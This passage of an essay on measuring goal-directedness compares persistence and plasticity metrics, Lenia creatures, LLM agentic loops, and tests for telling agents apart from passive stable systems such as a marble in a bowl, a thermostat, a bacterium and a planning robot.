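When we know where the goal is, we can measure whether a system heads for it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turn persistence and plasticity into numbers. (McShea is the biologist who explains goal-directedness by fields.) Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where G is the number of moves toward the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the share of moves that would be toward the goal by chance. P is about 0 for a random walker and 1 for one that always moves toward the goal. Nobody has to disturb the system, because Lee and McShea reason that a perturbation merely puts it in a new place, and what matters is where it tends to go from there.

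Plasticity is

Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of the line that best fits path length against starting distance. If starting a metre further away adds only a metre to the path, Q is 1. If it adds four metres, Q is 1/4.

They first applied the formulas to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily toward one end. A bacterium swims straight, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its runs are longer when the concentration is rising. In one typical part of the channel, 14,329 of 27,560 half-second moves were toward the higher concentration. That is 52 percent, so P is 0.04. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another further up the channel.

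In the second demonstration, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a 17 by 9 grid. Over 40 runs, the person began to feel the heat an average of 3.9 grid units from the source. Between three and four units away, 85 of 120 moves (71 percent) were toward the source, compared with 44 percent expected by chance, so P was 0.48. From four to twelve units away, P ranged from 0.09 to 0.26. Plasticity was only 0.18.

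Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species because the tasks were so different. But they conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had the reverse. The bacterial data support this only weakly. If all moves are equally long, a walker on a line with a persistence of 0.04 gains on average only 0.04 of a step per step. Its path should be about 25 times as long as its starting distance, which would make its plasticity 0.04 as well. The measured plasticities were much higher, probably because the study counted only bacteria that reached the finishing line during the recording, and these would be the ones that happened to swim fairly directly. Lee and McShea mention this selection but see no reason to think it biases the slope. The gap between expected and measured plasticity is much smaller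 in the human runs, which all continued until the person found the source. Moves toward the source exceeded moves away from it by 23 percent of the total, close to the plasticity of 0.18.

They state that the measures alone are not enough to determine whether a system is goal-directed, and they propose no threshold. The measures are for systems that people already agree have goals, for example to compare two related species of migrating bird. This restriction matters because a marble rolling slowly through syrup to the bottom of a track scores 1 on both measures, far above the bacteria and the person. It scores this high because every move it makes is toward the bottom, by the shortest path.

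### Lenia's creatures and blind regions

Cool and colleagues covered single spots on creatures in Lenia with small blind patches, and also let the creatures run into larger regions from which the update rule received no information. For the larger regions, they tested four self-maintaining patterns in ten environments, starting each pattern at the centre with each of 360 headings and running it for 2,000 steps. The creatures were not given a goal, and nothing in the rule is designed to make them avoid blind regions, but three of the four patterns tended to turn away from them, while the fourth usually died on contact.

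Cool and colleagues measured recovery with a distance that ignores a creature's position and orientation. They sorted the values of its active cells from highest to lowest, lined them up with the creature's typical sorted values, and took the average difference. They counted a creature as recovered if this distance, averaged over five successive steps, was within the range seen in undisturbed creatures, as dead if its cell values added up to less than 0.01, and as having failed to recover otherwise. Sorting also discards shape, so a scrambled creature with the typical cell values would be at distance zero. Cool and colleagues accept that the measure can fail to distinguish different patterns, but report that it reliably separated the outcomes they cared about.

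The small patches help explain the turning. A patch on one side of a creature generally made it turn toward the opposite side. Patches caused large turns at spots next to those where they killed the creature or prevented recovery. Large turns followed only long recoveries in which the creature became badly distorted, though many such recoveries produced hardly any turn. Some patches just ahead of the fatal spots nearly reversed the heading of Orbium, the pattern that survived longest on average. No patch killed the pattern K6s, though a few permanently changed its form. K6s turned only weakly and often slid along the edges of blind regions.

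Cool and colleagues call heading a *free variable* because a creature keeps the same form whichever way it faces. On their account, a mild disturbance leaves the creature deep inside its basin and hardly affects its heading, while one that pushes it near the basin's edge can leave it with a different heading after it recovers. This account fits the data, although they inferred closeness to the edge from the position of the fatal spots and did not measure it. It does not explain why the creatures turn away from blind regions rather than toward them. Cool and colleagues treat that as a property of each pattern that could have been different.

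They would like to replace Heylighen's energy condition with a scale of goal-directedness, which might take into account how many free variables an attractor has, how disturbances shift them, and what happens near the edge of the basin. They have not yet constructed this scale, and very simple systems have some of these features. A marble in a long level gutter can rest anywhere along it, so its resting place is a free variable, and pushing it at an angle with a finger sends it along the gutter, away from the finger. The marble differs from the creatures in that even a gentle push shifts its resting place. But it is hard to see why that should count against the marble, since a creature that could turn without nearly dying would be better at avoiding danger.

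### Language models in loops

A language model becomes a sort of dynamical system if each output serves as its next input. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, started a small model with one sentence about the power of music to connect people and repeated the same instruction 50 times. Tacheny then converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used these lists to score how similar the texts were, with 1 as the maximum. The results for two instructions were as follows.

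| Instruction | Similarity to the previous text | Similarity to the first text | Clusters of similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the sentence more fluent but keep its meaning | 0.82 to 0.95 | About 0.75 | One to five, depending on the threshold |
| Summarize the text, then negate its main idea | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 | Mostly below 0.2 | None |

Tacheny calls a loop contractive if it eventually stays within one cluster, oscillatory if it keeps moving among several, and exploratory if it never settles. The first loop was contractive and the second exploratory.

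"Contractive" has a different meaning here than in control theory. Tacheny followed one run for each instruction and compared it with its own past, so the experiment does not show whether different runs approach each other. Runs that began with different subjects probably would not. A model that kept the meaning of a sentence about volcanoes would still be writing about volcanoes after 50 steps. The apparent attractor may therefore be only the subject of the first sentence, which the instruction preserves.

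Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found oscillation. They had several models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row, and each paraphrase tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. Their measure of this repetition is 1 if every text is identical to the one two steps before. When they altered 5 percent of the text after every round, the measure fell from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonym substitutions and to 0.62 with word swaps. Most of the cycle survived, which resembles persistence, but returning to an earlier wording is an easy way to paraphrase, and the task does not favour either wording in the cycle.

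Perturbation tests on these loops need a baseline because the models choose words partly at random. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) found that about 35 percent of identical, undisturbed pairs ended in different clusters. If half the loops end in a different cluster after new text is inserted, the insertion accounts for only about 15 percentage points. The paper also separates brief displacement from lasting escape. Lasting escape was less common when a loop kept only its most recent text, largely because the inserted words were no longer in that text by the end. A loop can recover this way without being goal-directed.

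There is better evidence that different runs can end in the same few places. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment in which loops turned text into images and images back into text, and 700 runs ended in just 12 visual motifs. This result is closer to a broad basin with a small target set. However, the motifs were generic, and the loops may have reached them simply because each conversion replaced unusual details with common ones. In that case, the convergence would be an effect of repetition rather than evidence of a goal. A loop that repaired a computer program would be more informative, because we could break the program in several ways and see whether the model made different changes to get it working again.

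## Which tests separate an agent from a passive stable system?

Tests for agency usually involve changing a system or its surroundings and seeing how the system responds. A good test should exclude passive stable systems, which return to rest through forces such as gravity and friction, without sensing or control. We can try the tests on four examples: a marble in a bowl, a thermostat that switches a heater on below 20 degrees and off above it, an *E. coli* bacterium swimming toward food, and a robot that has a map and a camera and plans a route to a spot stored in its memory.

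### Obstacles

The philosopher William James gave the best-known test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they stay pressed against the card. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path and arrive only if nothing blocks it, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path.

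A marble blocked by a card stops against it, as the filings do, but some passive systems get past obstacles. A stream runs round a boulder, and if someone builds a low dam across it, the water rises until it spills over the top. Requiring a detour that leads away from the target at first, as when Romeo walks away from Juliet to reach a gate, doesn't rule out passive systems either. A marble moves away from the bottom of its bowl every time it overshoots, and with enough speed it can climb over a small ridge on its way down. Romeo himself would fail this test if we measured his distance from Juliet along the shortest open path, because he gets closer with every step.

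A stricter version of the test would move the gate to the other end of the wall and see whether Romeo sets off in a different direction. The marble responds only to the slope where it is, so a change further along its path can't affect its first move. But this version doesn't exclude every passive system either. Suppose water from a tank on a hill runs through a maze of full pipes. It flows steadily along the route to the exit and stands still in the dead ends. If we close that exit and open another, the flow at the first junction soon changes, because the change in pressure travels through the water.

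The thermostat copes with an open window by running the heater longer, but if the heater breaks, it can't close the window instead. The bacterium keeps tumbling and setting off in random directions, so it eventually gets round most obstacles. A grain of dust jiggled by heat in the water would get round them too, but it wouldn't then drift toward the food. The robot finds a way round any obstacle that its map or camera shows. But one success isn't enough. Samengo points out that a car that once drove across town need not be self-driving, and that we have to vary both its starting place and the traffic.

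All these observations are of trajectories, though in more than one environment. The obstacle test therefore fits Flint's view that the ball in the valley and the ball with a robot differ only in degree. It shows which obstacles a system can get past, but we still have to decide how many it must get past to count as an agent.

### Opposed disturbances

William Powers, whose *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) applied control theory to psychology, proposed a test for what a system keeps constant. The experimenter guesses which variable the system keeps constant, disturbs it, and compares the resulting change with the change expected if the system did nothing. If the change is much smaller than expected, the experimenter looks for the action that opposed the disturbance. Finally, the experimenter stops the system from sensing the variable and checks whether the opposition ends.

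In Powers's favourite demonstration, two people hold the ends of two rubber bands knotted together. One of them secretly decides to keep the knot above a dot on the table. Whenever the other person pulls, the first moves their hand the opposite way, and the knot hardly shifts. Although the hand moves a great deal, the goal shows in the knot's steady position.

If the air outside gets 10 degrees colder, a room with constant heating eventually gets 10 degrees colder too, while a room with a thermostat hardly changes. The marble can also pass this part of the test, because a steady breeze that would blow it off a flat table moves it only a centimetre in a bowl. If we include the bowl in our prediction, the marble moves exactly as far as we expect, but the room's temperature would also match our prediction if we included the thermostat.

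We might hope to separate them by how completely they resist. The breeze leaves the marble a little off centre, while a good controller removes the error altogether. The usual method is *integral control*, in which the controller keeps increasing its effort for as long as any error remains:

dx/dt = −cx − w + d

dw/dt = kx

Let x be how many degrees a room is above its target, d the warming from the sun, and w the cooling from an air conditioner. The system can be at rest only when x is zero, because otherwise w would still be changing. When x is zero, the temperature stays constant only if the cooling equals the warming, so w = d.

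We also have to show that the room gets there. Let u = w − d, so that dx/dt = −cx − u and du/dt = kx while d stays constant. For V = kx² + u²,

dV/dt = 2kx(−cx − u) + 2kxu = −2ckx²

This is never positive, and it is zero only when x is zero. Since x can stay at zero only if u is also zero, every trajectory converges to x = 0 and w = d by LaSalle's argument. If the sun warms the room by 2 degrees an hour and c is 0.5 per hour, the room would settle 4 degrees too warm without the air conditioner. Integral control returns it to the target for any constant d.

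Now take a mass m on a spring of stiffness K, with friction b and a constant push F. Let s be its displacement and v its velocity:

dv/dt = −(b/m)v − (K/m)s + F/m

ds/dt = v

If we write x for v, w for (K/m)s, c for b/m, k for K/m and d for F/m, these become the controller's equations. The mass moves when the push begins, slows down, and stops where the spring balances the push. Its velocity returns to zero under any constant push, just as the room returns to its target temperature. Displacement acts as the integrator because it is the running total of velocity. A marble near the bottom of its bowl obeys the same equations. Every Lyapunov function and contraction metric for the controller therefore works for the mass and the marble too, so we can't tell from the dynamics alone which of them is controlling anything.

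Powers's test starts with a guess about which variable the system controls, and the equations don't rule out velocity. The mass's position does change, by F/K, so it is fair to object that velocity doesn't fit how we would normally describe the mass, but the test doesn't depend on that description.

Interfering with the sensor is a weaker test than we might expect, because we can disturb a mass on a spring in the same way. If the thermometer reads r degrees too low, the second equation becomes dw/dt = k(x − r), and the room settles r degrees too warm. If we pull the far end of the spring along at a steady speed r, the spring's stretch changes at the rate v − r, and the mass ends up moving at speed r. The two systems differ in their source of energy. A weak signal from the thermometer controls a much larger flow of power from the mains, while the spring pushes back with energy that the push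 put into it. We have to look at more than x and w to see this difference.

When the concentration of food around *E. coli* rises and stays high, the activity of its receptors changes briefly and then returns to its usual level, because chemical tags on the receptors build up or disappear until it does. The tags act like w. So the bacterium keeps its receptor activity constant, but it keeps trying to increase its closeness to food, which we would have called its goal.

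### Does control require a model?

Engineers have a theorem about what a controller must contain to cancel a disturbance. *The Internal Model Principle* gives the usual statement, that a feedback regulator must include a dynamic model of its environment, and adds that every word of this needs a footnote. In our example, the environment is the push d, which obeys the law dd/dt = 0. Once x is zero, w obeys the same law and equals d, so in this limited sense w is a model of the push.

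The controller's model has to match the disturbance. Suppose c is 2, k is 1, and the push oscillates at one radian per unit of time. With the integral controller, which models a constant push, x oscillates with 0.5 times the push's amplitude. Without the controller, the factor would be only 0.45, so the controller makes the oscillation slightly larger. A controller containing an oscillator of the same frequency as the push could remove the oscillation in x completely.

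If agents were the only systems that contained such models, we could look for the model instead of the goal. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* discusses how the theorem bears on the *agent structure problem*, which asks whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. The spring is a reason not to answer yes too quickly, because it is passive and yet its stretch matches the push closely enough that shopkeepers use springs to weigh vegetables. A passive device can also counter the oscillating push. Engineers can keep a vibrating machine almost still by attaching a small weight on a spring tuned to the frequency of the vibration.

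*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) states the theorem more cautiously, as conditions sufficient for a model to exist in certain kinds of control problem. It also proves that we can interpret any system with such a model and no outside input as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them by Bayes' theorem. We could thus interpret the settled spring as certain that the push equals w. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) accepts that such interpretations apply to systems that are not agents, and says that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

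If we rely on this kind of model, we are close to the view that goals belong to the best explanation of a system. Powers's last step, blocking the sensor, leads instead to the view that a goal-directed system needs both convergence and a separate channel that carries information about the variable. The thermostat has such a channel, since wrapping its sensor in a warm cloth leaves the room cold even though the heater still works. The robot and the bacterium, which needs its receptors to find food, also have one, but the marble does not.

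### Information

We may be able to detect the use of information without finding the sensor. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that responds to the state with one that acts blindly. They measure success by entropy, the uncertainty about the state in bits. If X is the starting state and C is the action the controller takes, then

reduction with feedback ≤ best blind reduction + I(X; C)

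The *mutual information* I(X; C) measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the starting state. So to beat the best blind control by a given number of bits, feedback needs at least that many bits of mutual information.

To prove this, we group the cases by the action taken. Within each group the action is the same, so the controller does no better than a blind one that started from the states in that group. Any further reduction comes from sorting the states into groups, which removes at most I(X; C) bits.

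In their simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If the controller acts without reading the switch, both positions remain equally likely. If it reads the switch and flips it whenever it is at 1, the switch always ends at 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If it misreads the switch 10 percent of the time, it has 0.53 bits of information, and the entropy falls by 0.53 bits.

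A controller with a reset button that sets the switch to 0 from either position can also remove one bit by always pressing the button, without any information about the switch. In both cases the switch always ends at 0, so someone who saw only the switch could not tell whether anything had read it unless they knew that there was no reset button. Touchette and Lloyd say that information is unnecessary if the controller can use actions that shrink volume in state space.

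Friction is a reset button of this kind, so no information is needed to bring the marble to rest in its bowl. Now suppose a marble moves through thick syrup on top of an upturned bowl, and its distance from the top doubles every second. Our uncertainty about its position then grows by one bit a second. A blind sideways push doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because it moves all the possible positions by the same amount. A controller that can only push sideways therefore needs at least one bit of information a second to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd make the same argument for chaotic systems, where neighbouring trajectories move apart under every available action.

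Agent theory researchers have used the bound as a partial answer to the agent structure problem. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs block sound without detecting it, while the headphones record it and play an inverted copy. The post suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for a model of the world, but not sufficient.

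Its worked example is a guessing game. A computer picks one of 32 five-bit strings, and a player submits a guess. The computer outputs 00000 if the guess is right and the string it picked otherwise. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last lowers the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. A blind player can lower it by at most 1 bit, whatever the starting distribution. The bound therefore implies that the first player has at least 1.17 bits of information, although the true figure is 4. A player who saw all five bits and always guessed the opposite of each would have 5 bits of information but never guess right.

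*Proof Explained* shows that the bound is tighter in a harsher game, where a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. A blind player can then no longer reduce entropy from any starting distribution. If the computer also picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four bits always guesses correctly and removes 4 bits of entropy, which is exactly the bound.

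The harsher game also shows why the comparison has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose the computer picks between just two strings. A player who sees one useful bit can remove one bit of entropy, while the best blind player is wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.5. If that blind player were the baseline, the bound would wrongly imply that a player with one bit of information must raise the entropy by at least 1.5 bits. The right baseline is no change, because a blind player who starts from a known string can keep the entropy at zero.

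This generous baseline makes the test easy to fail. In steady weather, a heater left on at constant power brings a room to the same temperature from any start, because heat leaks through the walls. With a broken heater, the room also settles at a single temperature, but a lower one. Both count as blind successes, since entropy measures how predictable the result is, not whether anyone wanted it. By this measure, a thermostat has an advantage only when the weather varies, and even then the bound may not reveal that the thermostat reads the temperature.

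A bacterium that made equally long runs in every direction would spread out instead of gathering near food, so the real one uses information. But the bound above covers only a single action, whereas the bacterium compares the current concentration with that of a moment ago. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for many steps very weak, because it ignores links between earlier measurements and the present action. That version guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit, so the bacterium's strategy might not.

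The information test supports the view that convergence needs a further condition to separate an agent from a passive stable system. The test also requires a boundary between controller and environment, and a list of what a blind controller could have done. Flint's definition was intended to work without that boundary.

### Changed consequences

Having information about the state is different from understanding what one's actions do. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a firm would change its prices if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to them, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

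In their main example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change should choose left to get to the right. A mouse that simply likes going right won't switch.

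A further experiment separates ends from means. If the mouse gets the cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up, it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. Its position therefore matters only as a way of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can give such a means as high a score as the end. Kenton and colleagues prove that a systematic search through experiments like these identifies which variables are decisions and which are ends. They assume that agents choose perfectly, that the experimenter can change how every variable depends on the others, and that the agents can find out about these changes.

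Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone replaces its heater with a cooler on a cold day. At 19 degrees the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room falls to 18, and the cooler stays on. But the thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn by reinforcement. The training process would produce a different program if actions had different effects, but a program that has finished training would behave as before.

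A single bacterium is probably in the same position. If biologists rewired it so that the signal that normally lengthens its runs shortened them instead, it would drift away from food. A population of such bacteria might recover over many generations, because any mutant that reversed the change would find more food.

Including the creation process raises a problem that Kenton and colleagues do not discuss. If a potter shapes a bowl to keep marbles in the middle, they would have shaped it differently for objects that float upward, so the marble, bowl and potter together pass the test. A marble in a natural hollow of the same shape fails. The rock in the pipe would also pass if a plumber had cut it to fit. The test may be right about the potter and the plumber, but it gives different results for two marbles that move in the same way.

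If someone swaps the wires to the robot's wheels, the result depends on whether its model of steering is updated. If its planner keeps using the old model, the robot will drive the wrong way. If it can learn from the first wrong turn, or if an engineer corrects the model, it will plan a new route. But then we have to explain why correcting the model counts as informing the robot, while swapping the wires in the thermostat counts as rebuilding it. One reason is that a single correction to the model changes the robot's plans for every destination, without anyone having to work out the new plans. The thermostat has only one rule, and swapping its wires replaces that rule.

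The simple controller that reverses its pushes if the first one makes matters worse can pass the test with only one bit of memory, so this test overlaps with the proposal to add learning to convergence. Kenton and colleagues present their definition as an alternative to, or an elaboration of, Dennett's intentional stance and the cybernetic accounts. The definition fits best with the view that goals explain behaviour, because it depends on whether a system acts because of the consequences of its action. Recorded trajectories are not enough to establish this, since we need to know what the system would do if the same action had different consequences.

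### Stored goals

An experimenter can also change the goal and leave everything else alone. For example, if someone overwrites the location stored in the robot's memory, the robot should go to the new one. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* presents its intervention tests as part of a framework for simple dynamical systems, organisms and AI, with the eventual aim of locating and controlling the goals inside AI systems.

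A changed destination isn't enough to show that a system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues object to Flint's retargetability criterion because intervening on almost any variable changes where a system ends up. For example, a toy car might follow a stored list of commands, such as three metres forward and one to the left. If we edit the list, the car stops somewhere else. But if we then start it from another place, or put a box in its way, it misses the new spot too. The robot, by contrast, reaches the new spot from many starting points and by different routes. So we have to repeat the tests for plasticity and persistence after each change to show that the memory holds a destination and not just a set of movements.

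The thermostat passes this combined test over a small range. If we turn its dial from 20 to 23, the room warms to 23 from any lower temperature and stays there on a cold night. We can also move a marble's target by moving its bowl, and the marble will reach the new place from many starts, but the bowl supplies the force, so we can't change the target without changing the push on the marble at every point. Turning the thermostat's dial, by contrast, leaves the heater and the room unchanged. The bacterium falls in between. Biologists have genetically modified *E. coli* to follow a chemical it normally ignores, but the part they added detects the chemical, so it is hard to say whether they gave the bacterium a new goal or a new sense.

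Under the 2026 proposal, the mechanism should also stabilize the information about the goal. The robot's memory might do this in the same way as the track with two hollows, so the part that keeps its goal fixed can be a passive stable system. A convergence test on the memory alone would give much the same result as a test on a marble. The memory's contents are a goal because of their effect on the rest of the robot.

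In language models, researchers first have to find the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a model that moves through grid worlds. The model's internal activity contains a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal. Before the model reasons in text, this activity also carries information about longer plans, and afterwards it mainly carries information about the next move. But when the researchers used simple *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one run into another, the behaviour did not reliably change. The activity they changed may not guide the model, or the model may keep the same information elsewhere. Until an intervention reliably changes the behaviour, the map is evidence only that the model has information about a goal, not that this information directs it.

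*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) intervenes on sub-goals encoded in language models, then uses a separate model to judge whether their output agrees with the new sub-goal. This tests the effect on behaviour as well as what researchers can read from the models' internal states. For planning tasks, it would also help to place an obstacle in the way of the new sub-goal, since a model might mention the sub-goal without being able to pursue it.

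Tests of stored goals support the view that having a goal depends on how a system computes, but a system can pass them without planning, as the thermostat does. The results for all five tests are below.

| Test | Marble | Thermostat | Bacterium | Planning robot | What it needs beyond undisturbed trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Fails | Mostly fails | Passes slowly | Passes | Runs in changed surroundings |
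| Opposed disturbance | Passes for velocity, but has no sensor to block | Passes | Passes for receptor activity | Passes | A prediction without control, and access to the sensor |
| Information | Fails | Passes at best in changing weather | Uses information, but the bound for many steps is weak | Passes if no blind robot does as well | A boundary, and a list of possible blind actions |
| Changed consequences | Fails, unless we include a potter | Fails without its designers | Probably fails without evolution | Passes if its model of its actions can change | Control over what actions lead to |
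| Stored goals | Fails | Passes | Unclear | Passes | Access to the part that holds the goal |
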